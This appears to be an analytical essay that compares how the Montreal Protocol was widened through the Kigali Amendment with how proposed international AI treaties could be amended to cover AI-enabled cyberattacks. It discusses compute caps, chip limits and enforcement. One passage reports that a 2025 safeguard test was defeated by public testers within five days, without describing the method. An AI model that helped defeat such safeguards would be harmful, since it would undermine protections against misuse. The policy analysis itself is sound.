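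The HFC-23 rule is unusual in the Protocol because it limits emissions. Venting the gas leaves no customs record, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" makes a breach harder to prove even when the measurements are clear.

### Illegal trade

Smuggling also makes the figures for other HFCs less reliable. As limits tighten, legal gas becomes more expensive. Rabe reports that HFC prices in Europe have risen significantly because owners of existing equipment still need the gas. Smugglers profit from the higher prices. Their shipments do not appear in import records, so a country's reported consumption can fall faster than its real use. There is no reliable estimate of how much this affects the global total.

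In November 2026 the parties tried to agree on better licensing, reporting and information exchange to combat illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat records that they could not reach a decision, even on voluntary tools, and postponed the matter to 2027. According to EcoPortal, they disagreed on whether the Secretariat should compile detailed reports covering online marketplaces.

### The United States

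In 2020 the US Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, with bipartisan support, to phase down HFCs at home. The Senate approved Kigali by a wide margin in 2022. Since then, US policy has partly reversed. Rabe describes how, by April 2026, Congress had halted contributions to the Multilateral Fund, which had historically received a quarter of its revenue from the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reduced border enforcement, and Rabe expected it to propose pushing back the dates in the AIM Act by up to ten years.

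President Trump had not withdrawn from Kigali, though, and Congress had not tried to repeal the Act. Much of the industry still supports it. States could also fill some of the gap. Thirteen adopted their own HFC laws between 2018 and 2020, and a five-year federal bar on further state rules expired in January 2026. Rabe concludes that US shocks to the system would be "likely significant but not fatal".

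A long federal delay would test the treaty's enforcement more severely than any case so far. The 2033 trade ban would not apply to the United States, which is a party to the amendment, because the ban covers only countries outside it. The other parties could suspend U.S. trading rights, as they did with North Korea's, but they would be restricting trade with one of the world's largest markets for cooling equipment.

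### The November 2026 funding deal

In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier contributions. The technology and economics panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica, so the deal covers between 41 and 57 per cent of it. The previous three-year budget was just under $1 billion, the largest ever.

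Donors had explained in July why they wanted a lower figure. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records several arguments:

- Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the panel to base its estimate on countries' actual consumption. The panel had calculated the required cuts from the baselines, as the parties had instructed it to.
- Australia and the United States said that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates led to large unspent balances.
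- Japan questioned the assumption that all 19 developing countries then outside the amendment would ratify it. The panel accepted that this was optimistic.

The donors' first argument follows from the generous baselines. The invented country above has a baseline of 12.6 million tonnes, and by 2029 its limit falls 1.26 million tonnes below that, to 11.34 million. If it still consumes only 10 million tonnes, it is already below the new limit, and a calculation based on the baseline would include the cost of a cut it does not have to make.

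Past spending also lends some support to the donors' position. The Multilateral Fund invested a total of US$295.6 million in the HFC phase-down over ten years, according to its *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling*. That total is less than the amount now left over. In 2025 the United States predicted that the Fund's committee would approve little more than half of the previous budget, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*.

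But low past spending does not prove that future needs are low. Much of the early money went on plans and training, and the more expensive factory conversions are only beginning. Developing countries must also finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030, a year after Group 1's first HFC cut. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon argued in July that the budget should match the panel's estimate because their needs were growing. Others pointed to costs the panel had left out, such as collecting and disposing of old refrigerant. Small countries added that they spend almost as much on training and administration as larger countries do, however little gas they use.

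The Secretariat calls the final sum adequate, but EcoPortal reports that many delegates thought it did not reflect the needs of the next three years. The panel expects the following period, 2030 to 2032, to require another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. If projects speed up before then, the parties will have to raise most of that money from new contributions, because little may be left to carry over.

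## Judging whether an AI agreement could be widened the same way

Writers on AI treaties often cite the Montreal Protocol, but no AI treaty proposal appears to draw on the Kigali Amendment by name. Most of these writers use the protocol as evidence that countries can restrict a dangerous technology, and pay little attention to how countries later extended it to cover a different harm.

### What AI writers take from the ozone treaty

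*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Protocol's success to scientific agreement on the risk, the existence of alternative technologies, and the financial and technical help that attracted developing countries. It warns that AI will be harder to govern because it develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose giving a single international laboratory a monopoly on developing advanced AI. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, writing that it moved the world from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". HFCs are safer for the ozone layer, but the Kigali Amendment to phase them down had been in force since 2019.

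The omission matters because the laboratory would also look for safer ways to build AI, and its solutions could cause new problems, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. If the laboratory found ways to get today's abilities from smaller models, other developers could apply the same methods to the largest models and make them much more capable. HFCs are a better precedent for that risk than for a successful switch to a safe technology.

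Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the exit terms of the ozone treaties, which let a country withdraw after four years with a year's notice. No country has done so. Finke also borrows from the Vienna Convention, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on limits. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would reverse the order, with governments limiting AI at once and spending up to five years agreeing on the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke is therefore planning how to loosen a treaty rather than how to extend one, as Kigali's negotiators had to do.

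Nuclear agreements are a more common model in this literature, and they include an example of widening. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded the mandate of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments gave the agency new work through a separate treaty, so they did not have to amend its founding statute.

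The Stimson Center's study of lessons for cyberspace comes closest to using Kigali as a model. It describes the amendment as a response to the side effects of earlier ozone measures and recommends that cyber rules be equally adaptable, but it mentions AI only in passing. These writers therefore have not made the comparisons between Kigali and AI treaties that follow.

### How AI agreements could change

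The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Villalobos and Maas criticize its exceptions for private companies, national security, national defence and work done before a system's release in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Governments can choose how to deal with companies. Ukraine, for example, declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" for them, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

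Removing an exception would be difficult because, under Article 28 of the convention, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. States that did not negotiate the text also need the parties' unanimous consent to join. Villalobos and Maas warn that many states may not join because they had little part in the negotiations. India has never joined the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, partly for that reason.

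The AI convention also has few members so far. CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention* (2025) counted 18 signatories in December 2025, and at least three more countries signed in the first half of 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not one of those members. In mid-2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed no date for the convention to take effect for the EU.

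Villalobos and Maas propose a separate framework convention, open to all countries, under which each new harm could have its own protocol. But a protocol binds only the states that join it, and the system loses coherence if different states join different protocols.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a more restrictive treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement,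 so that it can adapt quickly.

Another version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has stricter rules. The treaty's secretariat can change definitions and methods if a majority of the Executive Council agrees. Changing the purpose of an article requires an amendment that every party accepts.

| Agreement | Changing technical limits | Adding a new harm |
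|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds vote, with majorities among both developing and developed countries; binds all parties | Two-thirds vote; binds only parties that ratify |
| Council of Europe convention | Has no numerical limits | Every party must accept |
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Depends on the protocol | New protocol; binds only states that join |
| Draft treaty, website version | Majority of the Executive Council | Every party must accept, or none may object within 90 days of the Council's recommendation |
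| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Can change after the treaty takes effect | Power rests with a small Council led by the United States and China |

If amendments to the Montreal Protocol needed every party's ratification to take effect, Kigali would still not be in force, because 22 parties have yet to ratify it. The 90-day rule might have brought it into force by early 2017, since no party blocked its adoption. But governments in Kigali knew they could decline to ratify, and some might have objected if staying silent had bound them to the amendment.

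There is still a good reason to bind every party. Kigali can prevent most of the warming from HFCs even if a tenth of the world's users ignore it, but one capable country that ignores a ban on dangerous AI could cause the disaster that the others gave up their own projects to prevent. Requiring unanimity avoids this but gives every government a veto. As a compromise, an AI treaty could adapt the ozone treaty's rule for adjustments, so that changes bind everyone but need majorities both among the leading AI powers and among the remaining parties.

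### An illustration: adding cyberattacks to a compute cap

Suppose most countries, including the United States and China, have joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its stated purpose is to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Some parties now want the treaty to also cover cyberattacks that people carry out with AI.

The purpose clause would cover an AI agent that broke into computers without instructions, but not one following a criminal's instructions. Supporters of widening the treaty could argue, as supporters of the Kigali Amendment did about HFCs, that the treaty had contributed to the new harm. A cap on compute encourages companies to get more ability out of smaller training runs, which produce models that criminals can more easily obtain and run. A broader purpose clause would avoid the dispute. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare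 and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety protocol that covers both loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon, including in cyberattacks.

Other forums already deal with cyberattacks. The Stimson Center describes UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024. A government that opposed the amendment could say the issue belonged in those forums, just as opponents of HFC controls said HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. Kigali's solution would work here too. The parties could leave state conduct and criminal prosecution to the existing forums, limit their own amendment to the AI models that make attacks easier, and state that it replaces no other commitment.

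It is much harder to find something to count. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At about 5 × 10^14 useful calculations per second for each chip, a group with 16 of them would need about four years to reach the training cap:

16 × 5 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second
10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4 years

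The chip limit therefore works well against secret training, but a group that has copied a finished model can skip the training and use the same chips for attacks straight away.

The parties could limit abilities instead of compute. Finke suggests that a treaty might restrict any AI system that can carry out cyberattacks on its own at a certain level, but notes that nobody knows how to define such levels so that developers could not evade them. Kigali's percentage cuts would not work for AI models. A country that halves its HFC consumption roughly halves the harm it will cause, whereas a single copy of a dangerous model may be enough for many attacks. Copying a model also leaves no customs record, so inspectors would have trouble detecting it, as they do with HFC-23, which factories can vent unseen.

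Substitutes are also less satisfactory for AI than they were for HFCs. A new refrigerant can cool a room with less warming of the climate, but a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Companies can train models to refuse harmful requests or give only trusted defenders access to the strongest models. Finke describes a 2025 test of one such safeguard. In about 3,000 hours, no tester found one method that defeated it on all ten harmful tasks. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Safeguards may have improved since then, and companies with good ones would gain from a rule that required them, much as some refrigerant makers gained from Kigali. But a safeguard does little good once someone has stolen the model and can remove it.

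Kigali could give developing countries later deadlines because a few more years of HFC use in one country add little to global warming. If an AI agreement let one country build models for cyberattacks for a few more years, those models could do serious damage elsewhere. Later deadlines would be safer for defensive duties, such as replacing outdated software in hospitals and power stations. According to the Stimson Center, many countries accept less secure technology because it is cheap and lets them digitize quickly. A fund like the Multilateral Fund could pay the extra cost of secure systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want countries to share the economic benefits of AI, which would give poorer governments another reason to join.

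Countries that stay out need to face a penalty. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them, while Villalobos and Maas suggest restricting their access to members' markets. Denying chips would put strong pressure on a country because few companies can produce them. But a country that refuses an ozone amendment loses trade only in the chemicals the amendment covers, whereas the same AI chips can help with cyberattacks and run hospitals. The parties would have to cut off chips to a country that had accepted the original cap but refused the amendment, or find a different penalty. Chips also keep working for years after delivery, so the penalty would take time to have an effect.

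### Objections to the comparison

Kigali's supporters could rely on a treaty with almost universal membership and an established fund, and no AI agreement has either. Villalobos and Maas fear that governments will form rival groups, with the United States and its allies agreeing on the safety of models and China leading a coalition of poorer countries that want a share of the benefits. Members of the ozone treaty also lacked trust at first, and built it partly through the fund. Members of an AI agreement could build trust in a similar way, but governments should not expect to widen the agreement until it has delivered something of value to the countries whose consent they need.

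Another objection is that software is harder to count than chemicals. Measuring training compute partly answers this, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, and Hausenloy and colleagues note that cloud companies already track how much compute their customers use. But a given amount of compute produces better models every year. Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP today, and that better methods halve the requirement each year. After three years it takes 10^24 FLOP, so a developer can build the model without exceeding the cap.

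A tonne of HFC-134a does about as much harm now as it did in 2016, but an AI treaty would have to lower its cap repeatedly just to provide the same protection. It would need something like the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure from the start, with votes far more often than every four years.

Rivalry is a more serious obstacle. No army depended on HFCs for an advantage over its enemies, and manufacturers could sell the substitutes. AI matters to both military and economic power, and Finke estimates that the United States leads China by only about seven months. Rivals have limited their weapons by treaty before, but those treaties have proved fragile. Finke lists the United States leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, North Korea announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia suspending its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United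 States.

To address distrust, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each be able to check the other's compliance independently, as well as through the treaty's inspectors. That could work for large data centres, which are hard to hide. It would work less well for cyberattacks, because governments carry them out in secret and would not want to reveal their tools. The two countries might more easily agree to act against criminals, who threaten both, and leave out military operations. This would resemble the HFC deal, in which the parties accepted exemptions to reach agreement, but it would exempt some of the most capable attackers.

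Kigali was also slow. The talks took seven years, and most developing countries don't have to make their first cut below baseline until 13 years after the agreement. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, according to Finke. But most of the seven years were spent deciding whether to negotiate, and an AI treaty could shorten that stage. The website version of the draft treaty requires the parties to formally consider an amendment once a third of them support doing so. Such a rule could have given the HFC proposals a formal hearing earlier, though it would not have persuaded China and India to accept them. Even the year of serious bargaining in 2016 would be a long time in AI development. Temporary limits during the talks, as in Finke's plan, would reduce the danger of waiting.

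Choosing how broad to make the first treaty is also difficult. Villalobos and Maas argue that a narrow treaty could fix the rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend. A broad treaty is easier to agree on, but it may require very little of governments, and the protocols meant to strengthen it may come late. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the Vienna Convention. The climate and ozone treaties all used the framework model, so the model does not explain why the ozone protocol followed so quickly. A more likely reason is the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole within months of the Vienna meeting.

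Villalobos and Maas recommend combining specific, enforceable duties where governments already agree, general commitments elsewhere, and a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. The hypothetical compute treaty could follow this advice by naming misuse in its purpose clause, applying the training cap immediately and requiring talks on cyberattacks within two years. Governments would then not need to spend years arguing over whether cyberattacks belonged in the treaty, although the talks could still fail.
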